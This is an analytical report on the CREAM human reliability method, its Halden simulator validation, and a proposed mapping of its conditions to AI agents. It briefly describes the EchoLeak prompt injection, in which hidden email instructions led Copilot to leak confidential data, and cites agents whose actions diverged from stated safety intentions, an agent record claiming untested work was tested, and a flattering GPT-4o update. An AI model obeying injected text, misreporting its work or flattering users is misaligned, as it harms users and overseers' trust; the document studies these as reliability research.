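Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the results for all 13 actions, nine from the tube rupture and four from the loss of feedwater. They received descriptions of the scenarios, the procedures, the simulator and the crews, and every team saw the answers to all the teams' questions. For each action, every team gave a failure probability, the main factors that would affect the crews and a description of what would probably happen.

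The study's experts ranked the actions by difficulty before they looked at how well the predictions matched. They considered near misses and visible struggles as well as failures, so two actions with the same number of failures could have different ranks.

### What the CREAM team predicted

The CREAM team used the extended method. The table lists the nine tube-rupture actions from hardest to easiest, with the conditions that the team rated as improving reliability. (The fifth, sixth and seventh actions tied.)

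| Action | Version | Crews that failed | Conditions rated as improving reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the leaking valve, indicator wrongly shows "closed" | Complicated | All 7 | Procedures |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator | Complicated | 7 of 14 | Procedures |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | Complicated | 1 or 2 | Procedures, interface |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | Simple | 1 | Procedures, interface, training |
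| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator | Simple | 1 | Procedures, interface, training |
| Cool the reactor | Simple | 1 | Procedures, training |
| Cool the reactor | Complicated | None | Procedures, training |
| Block the leaking valve, indicator correctly shows "open" | Complicated | None of 7 | Procedures, interface |
| Stop the emergency injection | Simple | None | Procedures, interface, training |

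The only condition the team rated as reducing reliability was the available time for the first action. CREAM gave that action a failure probability of at least 0.21, by far the highest of the nine. The other eight probabilities were within 0.04 of one another.

Bye and colleagues judge the ranking "moderately good" because CREAM's probabilities follow the order of difficulty closely. But CREAM underpredicted failures on the hardest actions. If the true failure probability for the first action had been 0.21, the chance of all seven crews failing would have been about 1 in 55,000. Half the crews failed to isolate the ruptured generator in the complicated version, but CREAM's failure probability for that action was at most 0.04 higher than for stopping the injection, which no crew failed to do.

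Bye and colleagues say the eight similar probabilities span less than half a power of ten and all nine span two powers of ten. These figures are inconsistent. If the first is right, the highest of the nine probabilities can be at most about 12 times the lowest, so CREAM separated the actions even less than the second figure suggests.

### Why the predictions were so similar

According to the NRC report, the team assigned the same three failure types to every action: a delayed interpretation, a wrong plan after an incomplete diagnosis, and an action performed too late. Their nominal probabilities in Hollnagel's table are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.003, so every action started with nearly the same failure probability.

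The conditions then added little variation, because they mostly describe lasting features of a workplace, and the crews, their training and the control room were the same for all nine actions. The accident itself changed, but the team found it hard to express those changes in CREAM's terms. They had studied the scenarios thoroughly and discussed several possible problems, but few of these appeared in the final ratings.

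According to Bye and colleagues, CREAM has no condition for stress or for how hard an action is to carry out. The analysis team also failed to identify complicated scenarios and poor teamwork as problems for several actions. The team rated the procedures as helpful, although in the simple version of the scenario the procedure told crews to cool the reactor by releasing steam at the maximum rate, which they usually do with care.

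It also rated the procedures as helpful for isolating the ruptured generator in the complicated version. But in the same report's assessment of another method, the experts attribute much of the difficulty of that action to the procedures, which did not lead crews to the instructions for a ruptured tube.

The basic method would probably have separated the actions even less. With one to three good conditions and at most one bad one, all nine actions seem to belong in tactical control, which has a failure probability interval of 0.001 to 0.1. Two of the nine had failure rates above that interval, at 50% and 100%.

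### The misleading indicator

The valve action comes closest to a controlled test of a single condition, because both groups of crews did the same task and only the indicator differed. None of the seven crews with the correct indicator failed, while all seven with the wrong one did.

In the extended method, changing the interface from its best level to its worst multiplies the probability of an observation or execution failure by 10 and leaves interpretation unchanged. An execution failure probability of 0.003 would rise to 0.03, still far from certain failure. The CREAM team recorded the misleading indicator as a shortage of time rather than a poor interface, which raises the failure probability for all four cognitive functions.

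But each group had only seven crews, so the true failure probabilities could plausibly be as close as 0.23 with the correct indicator and 0.77 with the wrong one. That is a ratio of about 3, which would not be unusual for a multiplier. The result therefore shows that CREAM's estimate was too low, but not that multiplication is the wrong way to combine conditions.

Control modes don't explain the result well either. A crew in tactical control, following its procedures and checking its indicators, would have good reason to believe that the valve was closed. Every crew failed this action, and the experts listed the misleading indicator, the complicated scenario and the crews' way of working as the problems. They listed stress for three other actions but not for this one.

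### The assessors' verdict

The assessors considered CREAM's ability to anticipate errors its greatest strength. Going through the failure types for each step makes analysts consider mistakes that other methods might overlook. In most cases, the types the team chose covered the errors that crews made.

CREAM was much weaker at separating probable errors from possible ones. For three of the actions, the team predicted kinds of failure that no crew showed. In one of these, the crews actually struggled to keep the reactor's pressure and related readings stable while lowering the pressure. The assessors saw this as a problem of execution, which the chosen failure types did not capture because they emphasized thinking.

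The choice of failure type was also subjective, though it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The NRC report found too little guidance on how to make this choice, and often no traceable reason why the analysts had preferred one type to another. The analysis also took more steps than most methods require, without producing richer results.

CREAM's usual procedure keeps only the most likely failure type. The CREAM team thought this would make the probabilities too low, so they kept all the failure types they had identified and added up the adjusted probabilities. Before any weights are applied, the three types listed in the NRC report add up to 0.023, while the largest alone is 0.01, so the usual procedure would have cut the starting value by more than half. Bye and colleagues agree that following it strictly would probably have given considerably lower, more optimistic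 results. Their "fair" rating of CREAM's predictions therefore applies to a modified version of the method.

Forester, Dang and colleagues, in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, see a deeper problem in CREAM's standard calculation, which discards most of the potential errors that the method is good at finding. The team changed the calculation to keep them, but CREAM gives analysts no rule for doing so.

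One of the assessors' criticisms, that even good or bad conditions have little effect in the extended method, is weaker than it looks. They based it on finding that 62 of the 116 weights equal 1, but 48 of those 62 belong to levels that are neutral by design, such as daytime work or acceptable procedures. Among the 68 weights for good and bad levels, only 14 equal 1. The weights can also produce large differences, since the combined weight for interpretation ranges from 0.1 to 240. The predictions were similar mainly because the ratings and the failure types were similar.

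### Comparison with other methods

Bye and colleagues rated the methods on a scale from poor to good. The table compares CREAM with three other methods on three of the ratings for the tube-rupture actions. The method in the second row combines decision trees with a simplified relative of THERP called the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP).

| Method | Predictive power overall | Identifying the factors that mattered | Ranking the actions |
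|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | Fair | Moderately poor | Moderately good |
| Decision trees with ASEP | Fair | Fair | Moderately poor |
| THERP with expert judgement | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| HEART | Fair | Fair | Among the closest to the crew data |

CREAM was about average overall but worse than the other three at identifying the factors that mattered. Its guidance, which the table leaves out, received a rating of "poor".

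The same team applied both CREAM and the decision trees, so the analysts' skill probably explains less of the difference between those two rows than of the differences between other rows. For the misleading indicator, the decision trees gave a failure probability of 0.028, about an eighth of CREAM's. For isolating the generator in the complicated version, the trees gave 0.043, although half the crews failed. The team argued that its decision trees were not meant for difficult diagnoses.

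Other methods also underestimated the failure probabilities. CESA-Q, a method for finding harmful actions crews might take, gave 0.27 for the misleading indicator and 0.03 for the complicated isolation. HEART gave high probabilities for both actions, but they were still slightly too low and ranked the actions in the wrong order.

Methods that predicted one accident well did not always predict the other well. HEART was among the best at predicting the tube-rupture results but did less well on the loss of feedwater. The team using ATHEANA improved after it saw how the crews had performed in the tube ruptures and recalibrated its analysis, coming very close to the crews' results for the loss of feedwater. This suggests that analysts need data about the particular crews they are trying to predict, which they rarely have in a real risk assessment.

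### Limits of the test

Only one team applied CREAM, and only once. SPAR-H was the only method that two teams used, so for the others, the study could not fully separate the quality of the method from that of the analysts. Forester, Dang and colleagues warn that another study might get different results.

Fourteen crews are also too few to measure small failure probabilities. If the true failure probability of an action is 0.01, there is an 87% chance that none of 14 crews fails. If it is 0.001, the chance is 99%. Observing no failures therefore hardly distinguishes the two probabilities, although one is ten times the other.

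The researchers calculated a range of plausible probabilities for each action from the number of failures. When no crew fails, the range covers about three powers of ten and excludes only values above about 0.1. Assigning a probability of 0.05 to all nine tube-rupture actions, without any analysis, would have put seven of them within their ranges. Agreement with the ranges is therefore weak evidence, and most of the evidence comes from the difficulty ranking, which is partly a matter of judgement.

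The study also defined failure strictly. In several cases it required faster action than a plant's risk assessment would, and some crews that missed a deadline completed the action later and brought the accident under control. The observed failure rates therefore don't measure the probability that a crew loses control of a plant.

The study did not test the basic method. The NRC report states that the team used only the extended process, so nobody used the diagram to place a crew in a control mode or checked the four probability intervals. Crew performance was also scored by action rather than by control mode, so the basic method's main claim remains as untested as it was after the experiment with 24 teams.

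*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that, in the simulator runs, small differences in what crews did first led to larger differences in the state of the plant and in when the next signals appeared. COCOM would predict this. Crews also differed in how they shared tasks and made decisions. Most HRA methods leave out this variation, and CREAM's two calculations do too, because they fix the conditions before the task begins.

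The NRC later supported a second study on a US simulator to address the limitations of the first. It involved four crews, so it provided even less evidence about small probabilities.

### Reviews of HRA methods

Other evaluations reviewed the methods without running crews through a simulator. Chandler and colleagues compared methods for NASA on 17 attributes, including validation, reproducibility and sensitivity, and discussed an earlier draft with HRA specialists at a workshop in January 2006. They found that CREAM has no explicit procedure for identifying errors, and the Halden assessors later made a related complaint about arbitrary failure types. The two evaluations are not fully independent, because Ronald Boring worked on both.

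Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, examined the field for the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, which wanted to know which tools were acceptable in risk assessments. The Halden study addressed a different question, since a method can be well documented and suited to an industry without anyone having compared its numbers with crews' behaviour.

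In 2011, four researchers from the project behind the review by Adhikari and colleagues concluded more broadly that quantitative HRA is too poor for the summative estimates that regulators assume. These estimates give the probability that a system will fail, for example to support a licence. The researchers saw much value in using HRA formatively, to help designers and managers find and reduce the potential for error.

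CREAM's results at Halden fit this distinction only partly. The method's list of possible errors could help a designer, but Bye and colleagues rated its insights for reducing errors "moderately poor" because the analysis had identified only one condition that worsened performance. A designer who relied on the analysis would have learned that time was short for one action, but nothing about stress, teamwork or the procedure for releasing steam.

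### Hollnagel's disclaimer

In 2012, the year after the detailed tube-rupture results came out, Hollnagel added a note to his web page on CREAM calling the method obsolete and giving three reasons.

- CREAM concentrates on how actions can fail. Hollnagel now thought that analysts should study how performance varies, including when it goes well.
- It examines only one part of the system, the people. This had seemed sensible during the debates over first and second generation methods, but he had come to prefer describing what a whole system does over dividing it into parts.
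- It indirectly supports the idea of "error", which he considered empty as a theoretical concept. He added that CREAM doesn't really support it, but that nobody seemed to have noticed.

He also went through the words in CREAM's name and kept only "analysis" and "method". He thought his later method, FRAM, was what CREAM could have been if he had known more in 1998.

None of these reasons concerns the accuracy of CREAM's numbers, and the note does not mention the Halden study. An analyst who wants a failure probability for a step could accept all three reasons and keep using CREAM, because FRAM was not designed to produce one.

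Hollnagel remarked in the same note that people still seemed to use and cite CREAM. The applications to petrochemical plants, steelworks, weld inspection and reactor startup all came out between 2019 and 2024.

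## Which of the nine conditions have counterparts for AI agents?

No published study appears to apply CREAM or COCOM to AI agents. Researchers have rewritten the nine conditions for tankers, steelworks and weld inspection, and an analyst could try the same for agents. Most work that combines HRA with AI has used AI to help analyse people.

### HRA and AI so far

*KRAIL* (2024) splits the estimation of base error probabilities among four language-model agents, which examine the task, its context, the thinking it requires and its time limits. Xiao and Tong (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, use several agents to stand in for a human control-room team. *NuHF Claw* (2026) uses human error probabilities to filter an AI agent's recommendations to nuclear operators.

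*From Checklists to Chatbots* describes a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.1 invented steam generator tube rupture scenarios, the same kind of accident the Halden crews faced, and analysed them with a recent NRC method. Two experts in that method found gaps in the analysis. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, warns that language models used this way can make unsupported assumptions about the plant and produce plausible numbers that nobody has reviewed.

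HRA specialists have usually treated AI as part of the operator's surroundings. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest rating it under existing conditions such as the interface or training. They say it could come under teamwork if analysts treated it more like a person than like software, but they call that "science fiction at the moment". Human Reliability, a consultancy, has since proposed extending SHERPA, a method for predicting human errors, so that its task analysis, failure types and performance-shaping factors also cover non-human agents.

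The closest match to an HRA of agents is a framework for investigating incidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, take their error classes from IDHEAS, a method developed for the NRC. An agent can fail at observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution, which correspond closely to CREAM's four cognitive functions. They stress that these classes describe visible flaws in behaviour and don't imply that agents think as people do. They trace the errors to system factors, such as training data, and contextual factors, such as broken tools or vague instructions.

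Ezell and colleagues' main case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed prompt injection: an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. They say Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. In CREAM, the first would be an interpretation failure and the second a planning failure. The distinction matters because poor procedures multiply the probability of a planning failure by 5 but have no effect on interpretation. The public information about EchoLeak isn't enough to determine which failure occurred.

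Ezell and colleagues look for causes after an incident and don't estimate probabilities. *HIP-LLM* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates failure probabilities for language models using methods from software reliability engineering. It leaves out agents because the steps of an agent's task depend on one another. CREAM's extended method treats steps as independent, so it would have the same difficulty with agents.

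### A proposed mapping

Suppose an online shop has stopped taking payments, and the company assigns an AI agent to find out why. The agent can read logs, query a database and restart services. The table lists a proposed counterpart for each of the nine conditions.

| Condition | Nearest counterpart | Can an analyst rate it before the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Oversight: who reviews the agent's work and can stop it | Yes, but reviewers may become less careful |
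| Working conditions | Reliability of the network and services the agent depends on | Only as an average |
| Interface | Design of the tools and their error messages | Yes |
| Procedures | Instructions, manuals and worked examples | Yes, except for whether they cover the actual fault |
| Number of goals | Number of instructions and conflicts between them | Partly, since more can arrive during the run |
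| Available time | Limits on steps, computing or text | The limit, but not how much the task needs |
| Time of day | None | Not applicable |
| Training and expertise | Familiarity of the task from the training data | Roughly, by testing the model |
| Crew collaboration | Coordination among several agents | The structure, but not how independent the agents are |

### Interface, procedures and working conditions

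The interface has the clearest counterpart. An agent learns that a tool has failed only from text in its conversation, and the right response depends on the fault. The agent should repeat the request if a server is briefly unavailable, correct it if a field is empty, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how 13 open models respond when the same feedback arrives in different forms. After a temporary failure reported in the usual place, five of six mid-sized models repeated the request at most 37% of the time, and one of them never did.

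Woo and colleagues then built software that restates the failure in a new message and adds a sentence of advice. On ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail on purpose, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on a second set of 24 tasks, which included silently corrupted data and visible failures. Because the software changes both the form of the message and the advice, the ToolMaze gain can't be attributed to the interface or to procedures alone. In separate comparisons that kept the advice the same, the form of the message still affected what the models did next.

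In the extended method, the interface affects only observation and execution. Woo and colleagues gave models the same information in different forms, and the models chose different actions, which looks more like a change in interpretation or planning. An analyst who applied Hollnagel's interface weights to agents would therefore miss this effect.

Procedures also carry over well, since an agent can receive a manual as text. Two experiments that Woo and colleagues summarise suggest how much guidance can help. In one, a message naming the violated requirement and the tools available for recovery raised ToolMaze success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In the other, feedback that listed the permitted alternatives raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50. The failure rate with guidance was 0.81 times the rate without it in the first experiment and 0.39 times in the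 second. The tasks and models differed, but the gap makes it doubtful that one weight for "appropriate procedures" would suit all agents. In a third experiment, on database queries, raw error messages worked about as well as detailed guidance.

An agent may not follow even a good procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. Reviewers labelled all 557 failures of four models, and one of their six labels is for cases where the model gave a reason for taking an action that conflicted with the pilot's handbook. A benchmark that scores agents against the handbook would count every such decision as a failure, even one as defensible as the Davis-Besse operators' decision.

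The nearest counterpart to working conditions is whether everything around the agent is working. The AgentChaos benchmark injects faults into the connection between an agent's software and its model, and Woo and colleagues report that this lowers success by up to 50 percentage points. A drop of that size at least doubles the failure rate, because the rate can't have been above 50% before. If the agent had failed 10% of the time before, the rate would have risen sixfold, whereas CREAM's largest weight for working conditions is 2.

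### Goals and time limits

One of CREAM's conditions is whether an operator has more goals than they can handle. An agent may have standing instructions from its developer (the system prompt), a request from the user and rules in the documents it reads. The analyst can count these before the run, but not the instructions that arrive later in web pages, emails or tool results. Two instructions that conflict, such as "restore payments immediately" and "never restart a service without approval", could cause more trouble than ten that agree, so the counterpart for agents probably needs separate ratings for number and conflict.

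Ezell and colleagues list conflicting instructions as a cause of incidents but don't report failure rates with and without them. An experimenter could measure the effect by giving an agent the same diagnosis task with one, five and twenty instructions, then repeating the test with two of the instructions in conflict. This would also show how many goals are "more than capacity" for a particular model.

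The counterpart of available time is a limit on the agent's steps, computing or tokens (the pieces of words a language model reads and writes). Such a limit is easy to look up, but CREAM rates time relative to what the task needs. A limit of 200 steps is ample if the payment fault takes 20 steps to find and too low if it takes 500. Ezell and colleagues also name these limits as a cause of incidents but don't measure their effect. They note that agents with more computing available can perform better, for example by trying a task several times.

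The match with COCOM is weaker, because a person's control depends on how much time they think they have. An agent that receives no count of its remaining steps can't respond to a shortage. It may diagnose the fault carefully until the limit cuts it off, and so fail without losing control. If the software displays the count, the agent might start skipping checks as the number falls, as a hurried operator would. An analyst would need to rate the limit and whether the agent can see it separately.

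### Training and experience

Most of the knowledge and skill an agent brings to a task comes from its training. A model may have trained on a lot of text about web servers and very little about the shop's payment software, so an analyst has to rate its training separately for each task. Ezell and colleagues list such gaps in the training data as a cause of incidents, and cite evaluations in which models succeed at a task in English but fail at it in other languages.

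Human operators gain experience on every shift, but an agent that finds the payment fault on Monday may start Tuesday without that experience. Unless someone trains the model further, the only new experience it can use is in its context, the text it receives with each request. Someone could add Monday's record to Tuesday's instructions, but the record would then serve as a worked example, which falls under procedures in the mapping. A manual and ten years of practice are different things for a person, but for an agent, much of the difference between procedures and experience depends on whether the text arrived during training or during the run.

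The developer may not be able to rate the training in advance either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later wrote that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem when combined. CREAM's rules for dependence between conditions would not represent this interaction, because the changes all belong to one condition.

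In the aircraft emergencies, the four models succeeded in 12%, 28%, 46% and 59% of episodes, so the weakest failed about twice as often as the strongest. This comparison shows how much the choice of model matters, but it can't isolate the effect of familiarity because the models differ in other ways too.

### Several agents as a crew

*Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* compares a single agent with a team of a leader, a planner and an executor. Both followed a 26-step procedure for shutting down and restarting a nuclear reactor, 100 times each. The single agent completed 66.12% of the procedure and the team 78.46%. These figures match 1,719 and 2,040 of the 2,600 steps in 100 runs, whereas percentages of 100 runs would be whole numbers. On that reading, the failure rate per step was 34% for the single agent and 22% for the team, a ratio of 0.64. This is close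 to CREAM's weight of 0.5 for a very efficient crew.

The total doesn't show that each part of the team's structure reduced some kinds of failure and introduced others that the single agent never had. One failure type in the study is a deadlock over rejections. A single weight for crew collaboration can't represent both effects.

A group of agents is a poor match for a human crew when the crew is supposed to catch its members' mistakes. Agents often run on copies of the same model, and *Degradation and Recovery*, a page on a personal wiki, treats agents that share one model as a degraded state because their judgement is no longer independent. Suppose an agent misses 30% of the faults in a piece of code. If a second agent's misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the faults. Now suppose every copy of the model misses the same 20% of the faults and independently misses each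 of the others one time in eight. A single copy still misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%, but two copies both miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%, and adding more copies can't bring this below 20%.

Copies may still be useful reviewers. Woo and colleagues describe an experiment with mathematics and logic tasks in which the same false claim appeared either in the model's own reasoning or as text from another source. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from another source. A copy that reviews another copy's work receives the mistake as outside text, so it might correct an error that the first copy would have left alone.

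### Oversight as organisation

For an agent, the organisation is the people and rules around it. The company decides who reads the agent's diagnosis, whether it may restart services without approval and who can stop it. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues that developers should reduce errors by managing agents much as organisations manage people, but it does not measure the effect.

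*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that a person and an AI system working together fail only if both miss the same hazard. It cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced clinicians' diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. When people oversee an agent, these roles are reversed, so the figure is only indirect evidence that human review would catch an agent's errors.

Review can also weaken over time. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work that experts who rely on accurate automation check less and consider fewer hypotheses, and then become less likely to notice when it fails. The company might reasonably rate its oversight as very efficient at launch and be wrong six months later, because the agent had been right so often. CREAM has no rule for adjusting the rating to reflect this, since organisation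 is not one of the four conditions whose rating can change in response to others.

### Time of day

In CREAM, night work reduces reliability because people tire and their bodies follow a daily rhythm, neither of which applies to an agent. The services it uses may be slower at busy hours, but that belongs under working conditions. Any effects of a very long run would come from the text that has built up in the context, not from fatigue or the time of day.

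The simplest solution is to rate every run as "day", which is neutral, and keep Hollnagel's diagram. At most eight conditions can then reduce reliability. The adjustment rules for working conditions and available time also become harder to trigger, because time of day is one of the five related conditions in each, and all four of the others would have to be bad before either rating fell.

### What the nine conditions leave out

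None of the nine conditions captures the effect of what is in an agent's context. Woo and colleagues found that in very small models, a record of a failed request raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure written by the surrounding software removed 76% of this effect, which would bring the probability back to about 0.18. Deleting the failed exchange isn't a safe remedy, because doing so severely impaired Llama models' decisions about when to stop. An analyst can't rate the context before the run because the agent's own actions fill it.

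Random sampling also affects performance. A language model usually chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs under identical conditions can differ. Woo and colleagues report that an agent's score on a standard set of programming tasks varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one run to the next. In the aircraft emergencies, some models left out a step in one run that they carried out in another run of the same scenario.

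In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) distinguish capability, or success on one attempt, from reliability, or consistent success on repeated attempts. An agent with a 60% success rate could have a 60% chance on every task, or it could always succeed on 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest. In the first case, it would succeed three times in a row on about 22% of tasks, and in the second on 60%.

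How an agent samples its outputs also affects what its failure probability means. Woo and colleagues ran their models in a mode that always gives the same output for the same input. An agent in that mode would either always fail or never fail on identical runs, so a failure probability between 0 and 1 would have to come entirely from variation in the inputs, including changes that seem trivial. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) accordingly proposes measuring how performance changes when an input is reworded without changing its meaning.

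The nine conditions also assume that nobody is trying to mislead the operator. The false indicator at Halden was part of a simulated accident, but the email in EchoLeak would have come from an attacker. An attacker can search for an input that works and reuse it, so the average failure rate under ordinary conditions is a poor guide to the risk. An analyst could rate exposure to untrusted text as a tenth condition, though its effect would depend on how hard attackers try.

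### Reading control from an agent's record

If control modes apply to agents, an analyst needs a way to recognise them. COCOM's markers include the planning horizon, the goals held and the checking of results. Feigh and Pritchett found no sign that software could use to detect an airline manager's control mode, but an agent leaves a much fuller record that can include its written reasoning, every request it made to a tool and every result.

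Checking is the easiest marker to read, because a check usually requires a request to a tool. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examines the record of a team of agents that had to fix a program's graphical interface. The record lists the fix as tested but contains no completed interactive test. In one of the aircraft emergencies, a model read an electrical fire warning at turn 19 and submitted its work as finished at turn 20. The reactor study includes omitted verification among its failure types, so human coders have already labelled this marker in agents' records.

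The planning horizon is harder to measure. An analyst could count how many of its announced steps an agent carries out, but Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its action, so actions are safer evidence. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) includes loops of repeated steps and stopping too early among its failure patterns, and both are visible without the reasoning. In one benchmark that Woo and colleagues describe, agents made three or more consecutive requests to the same tool in up to 22.2% of trials. But repetition alone doesn't indicate poor control. Repeating a request makes sense when a server is briefly unavailable but not when the agent lacks permission, so the analyst also has to know what kind of fault occurred.

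An agent's stated goals may not be the ones that guide its actions. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) is a case study of long tasks in which agents' actions diverged from their stated safety intentions. An analyst who counted stated goals would have placed such an agent in a better control mode than its behaviour justified.

Ezell and colleagues note that developers may keep the records only briefly, as when Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Reviewers of the aircraft emergencies labelled only failed episodes, so their counts can't show whether successful runs skipped as many checks.

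Predicting failures from an agent's control mode can also be circular. If a procedure requires a check, skipping it is already a failure, so a mode defined by skipped checks would predict failure automatically. An analyst could avoid this by judging the agent's control from the early steps of a run and counting failures only in the later ones. The reactor procedure would suit this test because it has 26 steps and the researchers ran it 100 times with each design.

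## Do language models switch between regimes or degrade gradually?

A mode-based model suits AI agents only if their behaviour falls into regimes, meaning periods with distinct failure rates that an agent enters and leaves abruptly. Suppose the agent looking for the payment fault takes 100 steps. If it switches regimes, it might make a wrong request at 2% of steps until step 60 and at 40% after that. If it degrades gradually, its error rate might rise from 2% to 40% over the whole run.

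A switch requires at least two clearly different failure rates and a sudden move between them. The change also has to last, since one wrong request followed by normal work is only an error. A steep decline is not enough, because a multiplier model with large factors can also produce one. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies a similar definition to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. It looks for hidden states that persist and govern how the activations develop, but such a state would not necessarily have its own failure rate.

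### Scoring and averaging

The way researchers score results can create the appearance of a jump where none exists. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as developers built larger models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument as saying that all-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth improvement look like a step. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 33% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 77% of the time. When conditions get worse, the same scoring can make a gradual decline look like a sudden failure.

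The scoring method does not explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scores on two sets of exam questions with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply from a certain point in training.

Averaging has the opposite effect and can hide real jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models of increasing size from many random starting points. The training runs split into successes and failures, so average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size while the most common outcome jumped. Something similar could happen with agents. If an agent has a 1% chance each minute of going permanently off course, every failure is sudden, but the share of runs still on course falls smoothly, to about 50% after 69 minutes and 25% after 138.

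### Adding instructions one at a time

Experiments that vary the number of instructions come closest to changing one condition in small steps. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 required keywords. With 500 keywords, the best models included 68% of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes three patterns in the results. The performance of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, and that of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem in text before answering, were almost flawless up to a critical number of instructions, then got worse quickly and gave unstable results.

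The researchers scored each keyword separately, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the threshold in the reasoning models. The instability is also consistent with a mixture of good and bad reports. Confirming a switch would require checking whether the scores of individual reports just past the threshold form two groups.

Newer models have surpassed these figures. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from the software vendor Arize, reports a roughly tenfold gain in a 2026 rerun of the test. This does not settle whether performance declines gradually or drops at a threshold, because the threshold may only have moved higher.

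Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, shows that the same answers can suggest a gentle decline or a collapse, depending on how they are scored. She gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, between one and twelve instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. On average, a model given one instruction followed it 72% of the time, and each added instruction cut the rate per instruction to about 92% of its previous value. With eight instructions, models followed any given one 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

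Those averages also hide differences between models. If every model had a 41% chance of following each of eight instructions, independently of the others, it would follow all eight 0.08% of the time, about one seventy-fifth of the rate Vasileva observed. The observed rate is probably higher because a few strong models, on the easier combinations, account for most of the complete successes. GPT-5.5 followed every instruction in more than half of cases until there were seven instructions, while 12 of the 15 models dropped below half at three or fewer.

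Another apparent collapse also fits steady growth in the failure rate. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules and counted the essays that broke none. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5. The last column is the failure rate per rule that would produce these results if rules failed independently.

| Rules | Essays that broke no rule | Implied failure rate per rule |
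|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 75% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 24% | 3.5% |
| 80 | None of 160 | At least several per cent |

A multiplier model would also predict the result at 80 rules, which Eliav describes as a hard floor. The implied failure rate per rule a little more than doubles each time the number of rules doubles. If it doubled once more at 80 rules, to 7%, about 0.3% of essays would be perfect, or less than one in 160. This calculation is rough because five of the rules were harder than the rest and appeared at every level.

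Of Eliav's five models, Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved in a way that looks more like a switch. At 40 rules, its rate of following them was 18 percentage points lower when they were written as prose than as plain lines, whereas the other four models differed by less than one point. In many of these cases, Gemini's response contained no essay, only the end of what appears to be an internal check of the rules. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, lists of words to replace in a meaningless text. The chance of a correct replacement declined smoothly as the number of rules grew, and the model could follow at most about 37 rules at 95% accuracy. Kutomanov needed a separate formula for the collapse of a whole answer. A model may therefore become gradually less reliable at each rule and still have a separate way of failing completely.

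### Puzzles that get harder

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the best-known claim of a sudden collapse. It reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi pass a certain complexity. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

The number of disks is a misleading scale for difficulty, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twelve need 4,095. An agent that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle in 77% of attempts with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its success rate would seem to collapse suddenly even though its error rate per move never changed.

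This can't be the whole explanation. *The Illusion of Thinking* also found a collapse in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model use a tool to make one Hanoi move at a time and see each result before the next move, but this did not delay the collapse. They describe the model as settling on one typical pattern of moves at each level and succeeding only if that pattern happens to be right. They call this "mode-like", meaning the statistical mode, or most common choice, not a control mode.

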